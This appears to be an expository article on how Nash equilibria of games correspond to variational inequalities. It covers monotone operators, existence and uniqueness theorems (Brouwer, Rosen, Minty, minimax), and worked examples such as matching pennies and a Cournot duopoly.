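# Variational inequalities and monotone operators for computing equilibria in games, and the limits of convex-concave analysis

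## How a Nash equilibrium becomes a variational inequality

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. A variational inequality is the problem of finding a point in a convex set where a given vector field makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with every direction leading into the set. When each player's loss is convex in that player's own choice, the equilibria of the game are exactly the solutions of a certain variational inequality, so a method for solving the inequality also finds the equilibria.

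The translation matters because computing an equilibrium is hard in general. Wadia, Dandi and Jordan (2024), in *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning*, point out that this difficulty matters for economics, which often assumes that a market is already at equilibrium. That assumption is plausible only if the participants have some way of reaching the equilibrium. They do in monotone games, a large class that includes every two-player zero-sum game with a convex-concave payoff, meaning one that is convex in the minimising player's choice and concave in the maximising player's choice.

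### Players, losses and equilibria

A game has players numbered 1 to n. Player i picks a strategy xᵢ from a strategy set Xᵢ, which contains everything open to that player. The strategy may be one number, such as a quantity of goods to produce, or a long vector. Write x = (x₁, …, xₙ) for everyone's strategies together. Player i's loss is a number fᵢ(x), which the player wants to make small. The loss depends on all of x while player i controls only xᵢ, and without that dependence a game would fall apart into n unrelated minimisation problems. A profile x* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every xᵢ in Xᵢ,

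fᵢ(x*) ≤ fᵢ(xᵢ, x*₋ᵢ),

where x*₋ᵢ stands for the other players' equilibrium strategies.

Nash (1951) defined equilibrium in *Non-Cooperative Games* using payoffs, which players maximise; a loss is a payoff with the sign reversed. In his games, each player has a finite list of pure strategies, such as heads or tails, and may randomise over it. A mixed strategy is a vector of probabilities that add up to one. The set of mixed strategies is a segment for two pure strategies, a triangle for three, and so on. This set is convex (it contains the whole segment between any two of its points), so a player can change strategy by a small amount, as calculus requires. Nash noted that the expected payoff is linear in each player's own mixed strategy, so the loss is too.

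In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player loses the other gains, and a single function f(x, y) describes everything. The first player picks x to make f small and the second picks y to make it large, so their losses are f and −f. A Nash equilibrium of such a game is a saddle point of f, a pair (x*, y*) with

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for all x and y.

### The game operator and its inequality

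Take a single player first, who chooses one number x from an interval and has a differentiable loss. At a minimum inside the interval the slope of the loss is zero. At the left end the slope may also be positive, since the player can only move right, and at the right end it may be negative. One line covers all three cases: slope at x times (x' − x) is at least 0 for every x' in the interval. When the player chooses several numbers at once, the gradient ∇f(x), the vector of partial derivatives, takes the place of the slope:

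∇f(x)·(x' − x) ≥ 0 for every x' in the set.

So no feasible direction lowers the loss to first order. Every minimiser over a convex set satisfies this condition, whatever the shape of f. The converse needs f to be convex, which for a differentiable function means that its graph never dips below any of its tangents:

f(x') ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(x' − x).

If the last term is never negative, then f(x') is never smaller than f(x), and x is a global minimiser.

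For a game, collect one gradient from each player. The game operator is the vector

F(x) = (∇₁f₁(x), ∇₂f₂(x), …, ∇ₙfₙ(x)),

where ∇ᵢ means differentiation with respect to player i's own strategy. F is usually not the gradient of the players' total loss, because it leaves out what each player's move does to the others. The variational inequality, or VI, of the game is the problem of finding a point x* in X = X₁ × … × Xₙ with

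F(x*)·(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

Many authors call this the Stampacchia VI, to tell it apart from the Minty VI, which has F(x) in place of F(x*).

Suppose the strategy sets are convex and each loss is differentiable, and let x* be a Nash equilibrium. Each x*ᵢ minimises player i's loss when the other players' strategies are held fixed, so ∇ᵢfᵢ(x*)·(xᵢ − x*ᵢ) ≥ 0 for every xᵢ in Xᵢ. Summing these n inequalities gives the VI.

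For the other direction, let x* solve the VI and pick any player i. For any feasible x that differs from x* only in player i's strategy, the VI reduces to ∇ᵢfᵢ(x*)·(xᵢ − x*ᵢ) ≥ 0. If fᵢ is convex in xᵢ, the tangent inequality then implies that x*ᵢ is a best reply to the rest of x*. Since i was arbitrary, x* is a Nash equilibrium. Paccagnan (2018), in *Distributed control and game design*, gives the full proof of this direction for games where each player's cost depends on the population average, and Awi, Hynd and Mawi (2020), in *Continuous time approximation of Nash equilibria*, start from the equivalence.

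Convexity of the losses is needed only in the second half of the argument, to show that every solution of the VI is an equilibrium. Without it, equilibria still solve the VI, but the VI can have other solutions. For example, consider the zero-sum game f(x, y) = y² − x², with both players choosing from [−1, 1]. The minimiser wants x as far from 0 as possible and the maximiser wants the same for y, so the Nash equilibria are the four corners of the square. The operator is F(x, y) = (−2x, −2y), and the VI has nine solutions: the corners, the midpoints of the four sides, and the centre. At the centre, both players are using their worst available strategy, but their gradients are zero and so don't show them how to improve. Solutions of the VI in games of this kind are called first-order stationary points.

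Convex losses are sufficient but not necessary for the equivalence, although Wadia and colleagues state the result as an "if and only if". For example, a single player minimising x³ + x over [−1, 1] has a nonconvex loss, but its slope is positive everywhere, so the only solution of the VI is x = −1, which is also the minimiser.

The first half of the proof also needs an assumption, which is easier to miss. The players' inequalities add up to the full VI only if X is a product, meaning that one player's choice never limits another's. Paccagnan gives a two-player example of what happens otherwise. Both players choose a number between 0 and 1, with losses ½x₁² − x₁x₂ and x₁x₂ + x₂², and the only equilibrium is (0, 0). If we add the joint constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, every point of the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 with x₁ ≥ ½ becomes a Nash equilibrium, but the VI has only one solution, (1, 0). At (½, ½), for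 instance, neither player can improve alone, but the VI inequality must also hold for moves in which both shift along the line together, and it fails for one of these. With a joint constraint, the VI's solutions are still equilibria but may not include all of them, as they do when the constraints are independent.

### Monotone operators

Writing the equilibrium problem as a VI helps solve it when F has some structure. Most of the theory relies on three definitions of this structure, each concerning pairs of points x and x' in X.

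- F is monotone if (F(x) − F(x'))·(x − x') ≥ 0 for every pair.
- F is strongly monotone with constant μ > 0 if that product is at least μ‖x − x'‖² for every pair.
- F is Lipschitz with constant L if ‖F(x) − F(x')‖ ≤ L‖x − x'‖ for every pair.

For a function of one variable, monotone means non-decreasing, strongly monotone means rising at a rate of at least μ, and Lipschitz means changing at a rate of at most L. In an ordinary minimisation problem, the gradient is monotone exactly when the objective is convex. In a game, monotonicity requires more than each player's cost being convex in that player's own strategy.

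Let x* solve the VI and let x be any other profile. If F is monotone, then F(x)·(x − x*) ≥ F(x*)·(x − x*) ≥ 0, where the second inequality holds because x* is a solution. When each player moves to reduce their own loss, their joint movement is in the direction −F(x), which therefore makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with the direction towards the equilibrium. Strong monotonicity keeps the angle strictly below 90 degrees, but plain monotonicity also allows the players to move perpendicular to the direction of the equilibrium. Much of the work on algorithms deals with this case.

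The existence of a solution comes from continuity together with closed and bounded strategy sets. Monotonicity alone is not enough, although Wadia and colleagues write as if it were. The constant field F(x) = 1 on the whole real line is monotone, but its VI has no solution because one can always move further left.

Checking every pair of points would be hopeless, and for a continuously differentiable F there is a test that looks at one point at a time. Let J(x) be the Jacobian of F, the matrix of its partial derivatives. The entry in row i and column j measures how the i-th component of F changes as the j-th coordinate of x grows. The symmetric part of J is S = ½(J + Jᵀ), where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. F is monotone exactly when S(x) is positive semidefinite at every point, meaning that d·S(x)d ≥ 0 for every vector d. It is strongly monotone with constant μ exactly when the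 smallest eigenvalue of S(x) is at least μ everywhere. Paccagnan quotes the result from the standard textbook. The reason is short. Put d = x − x' and follow F along the segment from x' to x:

(F(x) − F(x'))·d = ∫₀¹ d·J(x' + td)d dt.

The matrix J − S is antisymmetric and adds nothing to d·Jd, so d·Jd = d·Sd. If S is positive semidefinite everywhere, the integral cannot be negative. If d·S(x)d is negative at some point x for some direction d, then monotonicity fails between x and x + td for all small enough t > 0.

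Convexity of the individual losses is not enough to pass this test. If fᵢ is convex in xᵢ, then the i-th diagonal block of J is positive semidefinite. But the off-diagonal blocks, which describe how the players affect one another's slopes, can make J fail the test even when every diagonal block is positive semidefinite.

In a convex-concave zero-sum game they cannot. Rockafellar (1970), in *Monotone Operators Associated With Saddle-functions and Minimax Problems*, has a proof that needs nothing beyond tangents. Take two points z = (x, y) and z' = (x', y'). Convexity in x, used once at each point, gives

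f(x', y) ≥ f(x, y) + ∇ₓf(z)·(x' − x),

f(x, y') ≥ f(x', y') + ∇ₓf(z')·(x − x').

Concavity in y, with signs reversed so that the inequalities face the same way, gives

−f(x, y') ≥ −f(x, y) − ∇ᵧf(z)·(y' − y),

−f(x', y) ≥ −f(x', y') − ∇ᵧf(z')·(y − y').

Add all four. Every value of f cancels, on both sides, and the gradient terms that survive rearrange into

(∇ₓf(z) − ∇ₓf(z'))·(x − x') − (∇ᵧf(z) − ∇ᵧf(z'))·(y − y') ≥ 0.

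Since the operator of a zero-sum game is F = (∇ₓf, −∇ᵧf), this is the definition of monotonicity.

When f is twice differentiable, we can also see the same fact from the Jacobian. Its upper-right block contains the mixed second derivatives of f, and its lower-left block is the negative transpose of that block. The two cancel in the symmetric part, so the interaction between the players does not affect the test, however strong it is. Only the diagonal blocks remain, and convexity and concavity make them positive semidefinite.

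Rockafellar's version covers infinite-dimensional spaces and functions with kinks, where a set of possible slopes replaces the gradient. He credits George Dantzig and Richard Cottle with the earlier observation for quadratic functions. He also showed that the converse is false. A field on the plane that rotates every vector by a quarter turn, confined to the unit disc, is monotone but comes from neither a convex function nor a convex-concave one. Monotone operators therefore include more than those that come from minimisation and zero-sum games.

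### Matching pennies and the Cournot duopoly

In matching pennies two players each show a coin. The first wins one unit from the second if the coins match, and pays one unit if they differ. Let p and q be the probabilities with which the first and second player show heads. The coins match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and the first player's expected gain simplifies to (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The losses are therefore −(2p − 1)(2q − 1) and (2p − 1)(2q − 1), each linear in the player's own probability. Differentiate the first in p and the second in q:

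F(p, q) = (2 − 4q, 4p − 2), with Jacobian [[0, −4], [4, 0]].

The VI on the unit square has one solution, p = q = ½, at which both players toss fair coins. If q were above ½, the first component of F would be negative, which forces p = 1. The second component would then be 2, which forces q = 0, a contradiction. Values of q below ½ fail the same way with the signs reversed. So q = ½, and since that lies inside the interval, the second component must be zero, which gives p = ½.

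The symmetric part of the Jacobian is the zero matrix, so F is monotone. The product in the definition equals 0 for every pair of points, so F is not strongly monotone for any μ > 0. Its Lipschitz constant is 4. At every point F is perpendicular to the line towards (½, ½), so players who both follow their gradients at first circle the equilibrium instead of approaching it. Awi and colleagues use the same game with the roles exchanged and the coordinates rescaled to [−1, 1], and they note that the product is 0 there too. Borwein (2010), in *Fifty years of maximal monotonicity*, warns against treating such a case as a curiosity, because the whole duality theory of linear programming rests on an antisymmetric matrix of this kind.

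Changing the sign of one player's loss can make F non-monotone. If both players want the coins to match, both have the loss −(2p − 1)(2q − 1). Each loss is still linear in the player's own strategy, so the equilibria are still exactly the VI solutions. But F is now (2 − 4q, 2 − 4p), and it is not monotone because its symmetric Jacobian, [[0, −4], [−4, 0]], has eigenvalues 4 and −4. The game has three isolated equilibria: both players choose heads, both choose tails, or both choose heads with probability 1/2.

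The second standard example comes from economics. In a Cournot duopoly, two firms make the same good and each decides how much to produce. Let the quantities be q₁ and q₂, between 0 and 50 units, and let the market price be 100 − Q, where Q = q₁ + q₂. Each unit costs 10 to make. Firm 1 earns (90 − q₁ − q₂)q₁, so its loss is q₁² + q₁q₂ − 90q₁, and firm 2's loss has the same form. Then

F(q₁, q₂) = (2q₁ + q₂ − 90, q₁ + 2q₂ − 90), with Jacobian [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

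This matrix is already symmetric, with eigenvalues 1 and 3, so F is strongly monotone with μ = 1 and Lipschitz with L = 3. The value of μ also follows directly from d·Jd = a² + b² + (a + b)² ≥ a² + b² for any step d = (a, b). Setting both components of F to zero gives q₁ = q₂ = 30, a price of 40 and a profit of 900 for each firm. If firm 2 makes 30 units, firm 1 earns (60 − q₁)q₁, which is largest at q₁ = 30.

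If the firms produced 45 units in total, their combined profit would be 2,025 instead of 1,800, but each firm could then gain by producing more. The VI finds the point where neither firm can gain by changing its output alone, which need not maximize their total profit.

The two games also differ in whether their operators are gradients. A smooth field on a convex set is the gradient of some function exactly when its Jacobian is symmetric. The Cournot operator has a symmetric Jacobian and is the gradient of q₁² + q₂² + q₁q₂ − 90(q₁ + q₂). This function is convex, and minimising it gives the equilibrium, although it is neither firm's own objective. The Jacobian of the matching pennies operator is not symmetric, so there is no such function to minimise. The VI formulation handles both games in the same way, which is the main reason to use it.

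The Cournot calculation extends to n firms. The Jacobian then has 2 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else, so μ stays at 1 while L grows to n + 1. Paccagnan proves a general version in which firms trade several goods and prices respond linearly to average output. More elaborate Cournot models require either an assumption of strong monotonicity or conditions that ensure it. *A distributed algorithm for average aggregative games with coupling constraints* (Parise, Gentile and Lygeros, 2017) applies its method to several markets with transport costs and a cap on capacity, and its convergence theorem assumes that F is strongly monotone.

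### Origins

The first variational inequality came from a problem in mechanics that Antonio Signorini posed in 1959. An elastic body rests on a rigid, frictionless surface and sags under its own weight, and nobody knows beforehand which parts of its underside will stay in contact. At each point one of two sets of conditions must hold, one for contact and one for separation. Minimizing a function on an interval involves the same ambiguity, because the minimum may lie inside the interval, where the slope is zero, or at an endpoint, where it need not be. Signorini's former student Gaetano Fichera proved in January 1963 that the problem has exactly one solution. A year later Guido Stampacchia, who coined the name "variational inequality", published a more general theorem.

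Monotone operators came from the study of electrical networks. Borwein traces them to a 1960 paper by George Minty, and the first major theorem about them to Minty's 1962 paper. The theorem is that if T is continuous and monotone on a Hilbert space (a space, possibly of infinite dimension, with lengths and angles), then x + T(x) = y has a solution for every y. Minty's *A Theorem on Maximal Monotonic Sets in Hilbert Space* (1965) defined monotonicity for a set of pairs of points rather than a function, which allows several slopes at a kink. The two lines of work had met by 1967, when Minty's *On the generalization of a direct method of the calculus of variations* cited Stampacchia's 1964 article.

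Rosen (1965) had already taken the step to games by then, in an economics journal. *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* studied games with payoffs concave in each player's own strategy, allowed the players to share constraints, and let every strategy change over time according to a system of differential equations. It also gave conditions for such a game to have an equilibrium and for that equilibrium to be unique. Awi and colleagues believe Rosen was the first to approach equilibria through differential equations of this kind, and they credit Sjur Flåm with later recognising that monotonicity was the condition that made the approach work.

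## Existence and uniqueness theorems

A VI has a solution whenever F is continuous and the strategy set is closed, bounded and convex. The proof does not use monotonicity. If F is also monotone, the set of solutions is convex, and if F is strictly monotone, the solution is unique. When the players' losses are convex and their constraints are independent, the same results hold for the Nash equilibria.

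### Existence from Brouwer's theorem

Let X be a closed, bounded, convex set. For any point z, inside X or outside it, write Π(z) for the point of X nearest to z. This map is the projection onto X. It is continuous, because two points never move further apart when projected. A point p of X is the projection of z exactly when

(z − p)·(x' − p) ≤ 0 for every x' in X.

Now fix a step size η > 0, let all players take a gradient step at once, and project the result back onto X:

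T(x) = Π(x − ηF(x)).

T is continuous and maps X into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem there is an x* with T(x*) = x*. Substituting z = x* − ηF(x*) and p = x* into the inequality above gives −ηF(x*)·(x' − x*) ≤ 0, and dividing by −η gives the VI. Each step is reversible, so the fixed points of T are exactly the solutions of the VI, whatever the value of η.

*Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) gives a physical picture of this. A force pushes an object at a point x in X, in our notation along −F(x). The solutions are the points where the object stays put, either because the force is zero or because the boundary stops it.

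Philip Hartman and Guido Stampacchia published the existence theorem in 1966 with a different proof. The theorem is equivalent to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. To derive Brouwer's theorem from it, let g be any continuous map from X to itself and let F(x) = x − g(x). If x* solves the VI for this F, choosing x' = g(x*) gives −‖x* − g(x*)‖² ≥ 0, so g(x*) = x*. A general method for solving VIs would therefore also find Brouwer fixed points, so solving VIs is at least as hard in general. In *Hartman–Stampacchia theorems, Gale–Nikaidô–Debreu lemma, and Brouwer and Kakutani fixed-point theorems*, Gourdel, Le Van and colleagues (2026) extend the equivalence to the Gale–Nikaidô–Debreu lemma, which economists use to prove that market-clearing prices exist. Gérard Debreu had wondered whether the lemma could be proved without a fixed-point argument. The paper's proof cites no fixed-point theorem, but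 its main tool is equivalent to Brouwer's theorem.

The theorem does not require the losses to be convex, so it also applies to games with no equilibrium. *An Introduction to Game Theory* (Hajek, 2018) describes a game in which two players each pick a point on a circle, one wanting to be close to the other and the other wanting to be far away. No pair of points is an equilibrium. There is also no equilibrium when a minimiser chooses x and a maximiser chooses y, both from [−1, 1], with f(x, y) = (x − y)². The minimiser always wants to move to y, and the maximiser then wants to move to whichever end is further away. But F(x, y) = (2(x − y), 2(x − y)) is continuous, and every point with x = y solves the VI. At these points the maximiser gets its lowest possible payoff, but its gradient is zero.

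### Unbounded strategy sets

If X is unbounded, players may be able to improve forever by moving further out, and then there is no solution. To exclude this, it is enough that F pushes them back once they are far away. Suppose there is a point a in X and a radius R > ‖a‖ such that

F(x)·(x − a) > 0 for every x in X with ‖x‖ ≥ R.

The points of X with norm at most R form a closed, bounded, convex set, so the VI on this smaller set has a solution x̂. Taking a as the comparison point gives F(x̂)·(x̂ − a) ≤ 0, so x̂ has norm strictly below R. For any y in X, the point x̂ + t(y − x̂) therefore lies in the smaller set when t > 0 is small enough. The VI then gives F(x̂)·t(y − x̂) ≥ 0, and dividing by t shows that x̂ solves the original problem.

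Coercivity, the usual textbook assumption, is somewhat stronger. It requires F(x)·(x − a)/‖x‖ to grow without limit as ‖x‖ does. A strongly monotone F always satisfies it, because F(x)·(x − a) is at least F(a)·(x − a) + μ‖x − a‖² and the quadratic term dominates for large ‖x‖. This covers the Cournot duopoly in Sakos (2025), *Foundations of Variational Inequalities*, where firms may produce any nonnegative quantity. The general existence theorem in those lecture notes assumes bounded strategy sets, so it does not apply to the duopoly, although one can solve that example by hand.

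When X is the whole space, a solution is a zero of F, and growth of ‖F(x)‖ as ‖x‖ → ∞ does not guarantee that one exists. On the real line, F(x) = x² + 1 grows in both directions but is never zero. Arefizadeh and Nedić (2025), in *On Non-Monotone Variational Inequalities*, show that a solution exists if, in addition to this growth, F is continuously differentiable and its Jacobian is invertible wherever F is not zero. Their proof takes a point where ‖F‖ is smallest. If F were not zero there, the invertible Jacobian would allow a small move that reduces ‖F‖ further. The example fails the Jacobian condition at x = 0, where |F| is smallest and the derivative of F is zero.

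In infinite-dimensional spaces, the existence proof also uses monotonicity, because closed and bounded sets need not be compact and Brouwer's theorem does not apply. The standard replacement is the Browder–Minty theorem, which Felix Browder and George Minty proved independently. By this theorem, a monotone operator T from a separable reflexive Banach space to its dual takes every value in the dual if T is also continuous, coercive and bounded (it sends bounded sets to bounded sets). So T(x) = 0, the VI without constraints, has a solution. The theorem is unnecessary when each strategy is a finite list of numbers, but it matters when a strategy is a function, such as a plan over continuous time.

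### Rosen's conditions for existence and uniqueness

The Brouwer argument needs gradients, but a more general proof uses best replies and requires only that each player's loss be continuous in x and convex in the player's own strategy. For a profile x, let B(x) be the set of profiles in which every player's strategy is a best reply to x. This set is nonempty because a continuous loss attains its minimum on a closed and bounded set, and it is convex because the losses are. A limit of best replies is also a best reply. Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to set-valued maps, then gives a profile x* in B(x*), and such a profile is an equilibrium. Sakos credits this result to Debreu (1952). Rosen proved existence for games in which the players' constraints also depend on one another.

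For uniqueness, Rosen introduced a condition that he called diagonal strict concavity. In terms of losses, it requires positive weights r₁, …, rₙ, one for each player, such that for every two distinct profiles x and x'

Σᵢ rᵢ(∇ᵢfᵢ(x) − ∇ᵢfᵢ(x'))·(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) > 0.

With all weights equal to 1, this is the definition of a monotone operator with a strict inequality, and strong monotonicity implies it.

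Suppose a game with independent constraints had two different equilibria, x and x'. At x, no player gains by moving towards x', so ∇ᵢfᵢ(x)·(x'ᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0 for every i. Similarly, ∇ᵢfᵢ(x')·(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ≥ 0 at x'. If we multiply both inequalities by rᵢ and add them over all players, we find that the sum in Rosen's condition is at most 0, a contradiction. So there is at most one equilibrium, and exactly one on a bounded set. *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) still uses this approach for its own result, proving existence with Kakutani's theorem and uniqueness with the summed inequalities.

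The weights are there because multiplying one player's loss by a positive number changes F but not the game. For example, let f₁ = ½x₁² + 4x₁x₂ and f₂ = ½x₂² − x₁x₂, with both strategies in [−1, 1]. The Jacobian is [[1, 4], [−1, 1]], and its symmetric part has eigenvalues 2.5 and −0.5, so F is not monotone. If we multiply the second player's loss by four, the Jacobian becomes [[1, 4], [−4, 4]], and its symmetric part is diagonal with entries 1 and 4. Rosen's condition therefore holds, and (0, 0) is the only equilibrium. *Small-Gain Nash* (2025) relates this rescaling to an older question in control theory, whether multiplying a given matrix by a diagonal matrix can make its symmetric part positive definite.

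The condition is sufficient for uniqueness but far from necessary. Matching pennies has a single equilibrium, yet the sum is 0 for every pair of profiles with equal weights, and negative for some pairs with unequal weights. The same problem arises in rock-paper-scissors, where Sakos shows how to force uniqueness by adding a penalty of ½μ‖xᵢ‖² to each player's loss. This penalty makes any monotone game strongly monotone, but the new game's equilibrium is in general not an equilibrium of the original game.

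Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016), in *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*, study a game in which players bid for a divisible good such as bandwidth, receive shares in proportion to their bids and pay what they bid. They show that with two players who value the good linearly, the Jacobian version of Rosen's condition fails for every choice of weights, although the game has only one equilibrium. With equal weights, the test fails only where one player bids nothing. No equilibrium lies there, since a lone bidder could bid less and keep the whole good. Rosen's argument therefore still proves uniqueness in this two-player example if one applies it only to positive bids. For general concave utilities, Altman and colleagues replace his condition with a weaker one, which divides the bids by a function of the whole bid profile before comparing them.

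Verifying these conditions can be hard because the Jacobian test has to hold at infinitely many points. Leon, Sakos and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies*, prove that deciding whether a polynomial game is monotone, or even whether every player's loss is convex in their own strategy, is NP-hard once some player's payoff has degree three or more in that player's own strategy. They also show that monotonicity can sometimes be certified using sums of squares. The game is monotone if the polynomial d·S(x)d is never negative, where S is the symmetric part of the Jacobian, and writing this polynomial with sums of squares is one way to prove that. The search for such a certificate proceeds in levels, each a larger convex problem than the last. Under a technical condition on how the constraints are written, every game whose S(x) is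 positive definite throughout can be certified at some finite level.

With shared constraints, a game can have multiple equilibria even when Rosen's condition holds. In the two-player example with the joint constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, every profile on a segment was a Nash equilibrium, but only (1, 0) solved the VI. Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues (2017), in *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints*, use the term "variational equilibria" for those that solve the VI, and describe them as splitting the burden of meeting the constraint equally. Weighting the players' losses differently changes the split. If player 1's loss counts four times as much as player 2's in that example, the weighted VI has the solution (⅔, ⅓), in which player 1 contributes less. Rosen called the solutions of such weighted VIs normalised equilibria. He proved that at least one exists for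 every choice of positive weights, and exactly one if his strict condition holds for those weights.

### Minty's lemma and the shape of the solution set

The Minty VI asks for a point x* in X with

F(x)·(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

At a solution x* of the ordinary VI, no player can improve to first order by making a feasible move. The Minty inequality requires that, at every other feasible point x, the direction −F(x) makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with the direction from x to x*.

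Minty's lemma connects the two problems. Arefizadeh and Nedić separate it into two statements with different assumptions.

If F is continuous and X is convex, every Minty solution solves the VI. Let x* be a Minty solution, take any x in X, and apply the Minty inequality at the point x* + t(x − x*) with 0 < t ≤ 1, which lies on the segment between them. After division by t,

F(x* + t(x − x*))·(x − x*) ≥ 0.

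Let t shrink to 0. By continuity the left side tends to F(x*)·(x − x*), which is therefore at least 0.

If F is monotone, every solution x* of the VI is a Minty solution, because F(x)·(x − x*) ≥ F(x*)·(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every feasible x. The first inequality follows from monotonicity and the second from x* being a solution of the VI.

For a continuous monotone F, the ordinary and Minty VIs therefore have the same solutions. For each fixed x, the Minty inequality is linear in the unknown x*, so the points satisfying it form a half-space. The Minty solution set is the intersection of the convex set X with all these half-spaces, so it is convex. *On maximality of quasimonotone operators* (2016) notes that this convexity holds for any operator. When F is continuous and monotone, the solution set of the ordinary VI is therefore convex too. A monotone game with convex losses and independent constraints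 can have one equilibrium or infinitely many, but not a finite number greater than one, because every point on the segment between two equilibria is also an equilibrium.

The linearity in x* also helps explain how monotonicity can replace compactness in the Browder–Minty theorem. One proof solves the problem in finite-dimensional subspaces and then takes a weak limit of these approximate solutions. The values of F at the approximate solutions need not converge to the value of F at their limit. Minty's form instead evaluates F at a point x that does not change with the approximate solutions, so the inequality still holds in the limit.

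Without monotonicity the Minty VI may have no solution, as *Solving Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems exhibiting Weak Minty Solutions* (2022) points out. This can happen even with a single player, for example one minimising −x² over [−1, 1]. Here F(x) = −2x, and the VI has the solutions −1, 0 and 1. None of them solves the Minty VI, because gradient steps lead towards −1 from negative x and towards 1 from positive x. Some non-monotone operators do have Minty solutions. For the nonconvex loss x³ + x from the earlier example, −1 is a Minty solution because every gradient step leads towards it. The assumption that a Minty solution exists is called the Minty condition, and several algorithms need no stronger assumption.

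### The minimax theorem

In a zero-sum game it can matter who moves first. Whatever the function f,

max over y of min over x of f(x, y) ≤ min over x of max over y of f(x, y).

In max_y min_x f(x, y), the minimiser chooses x after seeing y, and in min_x max_y f(x, y), the maximiser chooses y after seeing x. The minimax theorem states that the two values are equal if f is continuous and convex-concave and both strategy sets are closed, bounded and convex. John von Neumann proved it in 1928 for finite games with mixed strategies, and Maurice Sion later proved a version that covers all games that meet these conditions.

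By the existence theorem, the game has an equilibrium (x*, y*). If the minimiser commits to x*, the maximiser cannot raise f above f(x*, y*), so the right side is at most f(x*, y*). If the maximiser commits to y*, the minimiser cannot lower f below f(x*, y*), so the left side is at least f(x*, y*). Since the left side never exceeds the right, both equal f(x*, y*), which is called the value of the game and is the same at every equilibrium.

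Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable. Let (x*, y*) and (x', y') be two equilibria of a game with value v. Playing x* keeps f at or below v against every y, and playing y' keeps it at or above v against every x. So f(x*, y') = v, neither player can improve on it, and (x*, y') is an equilibrium too. The equilibria therefore form a product of two convex sets, one for each player. The players don't need to coordinate on an equilibrium, and each equilibrium strategy guarantees its player a result no worse than v, whatever the opponent plays.

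This goes well beyond what monotonicity gives in general. It also helps with computation, because each player can look for a good strategy separately. Hajek shows that in a finite game the minimiser's and maximiser's problems are dual linear programs. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time.

The minimax theorem can fail when the function is not convex-concave. Suppose one player chooses x in [−1, 1] to minimise (x − y)², and the other chooses y in [−1, 1] to maximise it. This function is convex in x but not concave in y. If the maximiser moves first, the minimiser sets x = y and the result is 0. If the minimiser moves first, the best choice is x = 0, the maximiser then picks y = 1 or y = −1, and the result is 1.

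### Concave games that are not monotone

In a concave game, each player's payoff is concave in the player's own strategy, so each player's loss is convex in it. Rosen's existence theorem requires only that the game be concave, while the results on convex solution sets require F to be monotone. Every monotone game is concave, which follows from holding all players but one fixed in the definition of monotonicity. Leon and colleagues point out that not every concave game is monotone.

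A concave game need not have a monotone F. The smallest counterexample is the coordination game in which both players want their coins to match. If both receive 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the Jacobian of F is [[0, −2], [−2, 0]], which has a negative eigenvalue. Weighting the players' payoffs by positive r₁ and r₂ does not make F monotone, because the symmetric part of the weighted Jacobian has zeros on the diagonal and −(r₁ + r₂) off it, so it also has a negative eigenvalue.

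The three isolated equilibria, written as probabilities of heads, are (0, 0), (½, ½) and (1, 1). The solution set is not convex, because (¼, ¼) lies halfway between (0, 0) and (½, ½) but is not an equilibrium, since both players want to show tails more often there. The strategies are not interchangeable either, because a player who follows (1, 1) and another who follows (0, 0) never match. The equilibria also have different payoffs, since the players always win at (0, 0) and (1, 1) but win only half the time at (½, ½).

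Papers in machine learning sometimes overlook this distinction. Jelassi, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues (2020) write in the introduction to *Extragradient with player sampling for faster Nash equilibrium finding* that finding an equilibrium of a convex n-player game is equivalent to solving a VI with a monotone operator. The coordination game is a counterexample if "convex" means only that each player's loss is convex in that player's own strategy. Their theorems are unaffected, because their formal assumption also requires each loss to be concave in the other players' strategies and the sum of the losses to be convex in x.

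For twice differentiable losses, these requirements do make F monotone. Take a direction d and split the second derivative of fᵢ along d into three parts: aᵢ from player i's own strategy, cᵢ from the other players' strategies, and 2bᵢ from the interaction between them. Then aᵢ ≥ 0 and cᵢ ≤ 0, and convexity of the total loss gives Σ(aᵢ + 2bᵢ + cᵢ) ≥ 0. The quantity in the monotonicity test is

d·Jd = Σ(aᵢ + bᵢ) = ½Σ(aᵢ + 2bᵢ + cᵢ) + ½Σaᵢ − ½Σcᵢ,

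and none of the three terms on the right, with its sign, is negative. The total loss of a two-player zero-sum game is zero and therefore convex, so convex-concave games meet the assumption. The coordination game fails it only because its total loss is not convex.

In finite two-player games, monotonicity is a severe restriction. Let A and B be the players' payoff matrices, and let u and v be the differences between two mixed strategies of the first and second player. The product in the definition of monotonicity is then −u·(A + B)v. Replacing u with −u changes the product's sign, so F can be monotone only if the product is always 0. That happens exactly when each entry of A + B is the sum of a number that depends only on its row and one that depends only on its column. The game can then be turned into a zero-sum game by subtracting from each player's payoff a term that depends only on the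 opponent's move, which changes no best reply.

Some games with monotone F do not look like contests. Hajek gives a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a player receives 1 if both cooperate, 0 if neither does, 2 if only the other player cooperates, and −1 for cooperating alone. If the players cooperate with probabilities p and q, the first player's payoff is 2q − p, so F is the constant vector (1, 1), which is monotone. The only equilibrium is p = q = 0, although both players would prefer p = q = 1.

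### What existence proofs leave out

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but does not locate it. Hajek describes why mixed equilibria of finite games are hard to find. If we knew which pure strategies each player uses with positive probability, we would only have to solve a system with as many equations as unknowns. But the number of possible combinations of these strategies grows exponentially with the number of pure strategies.

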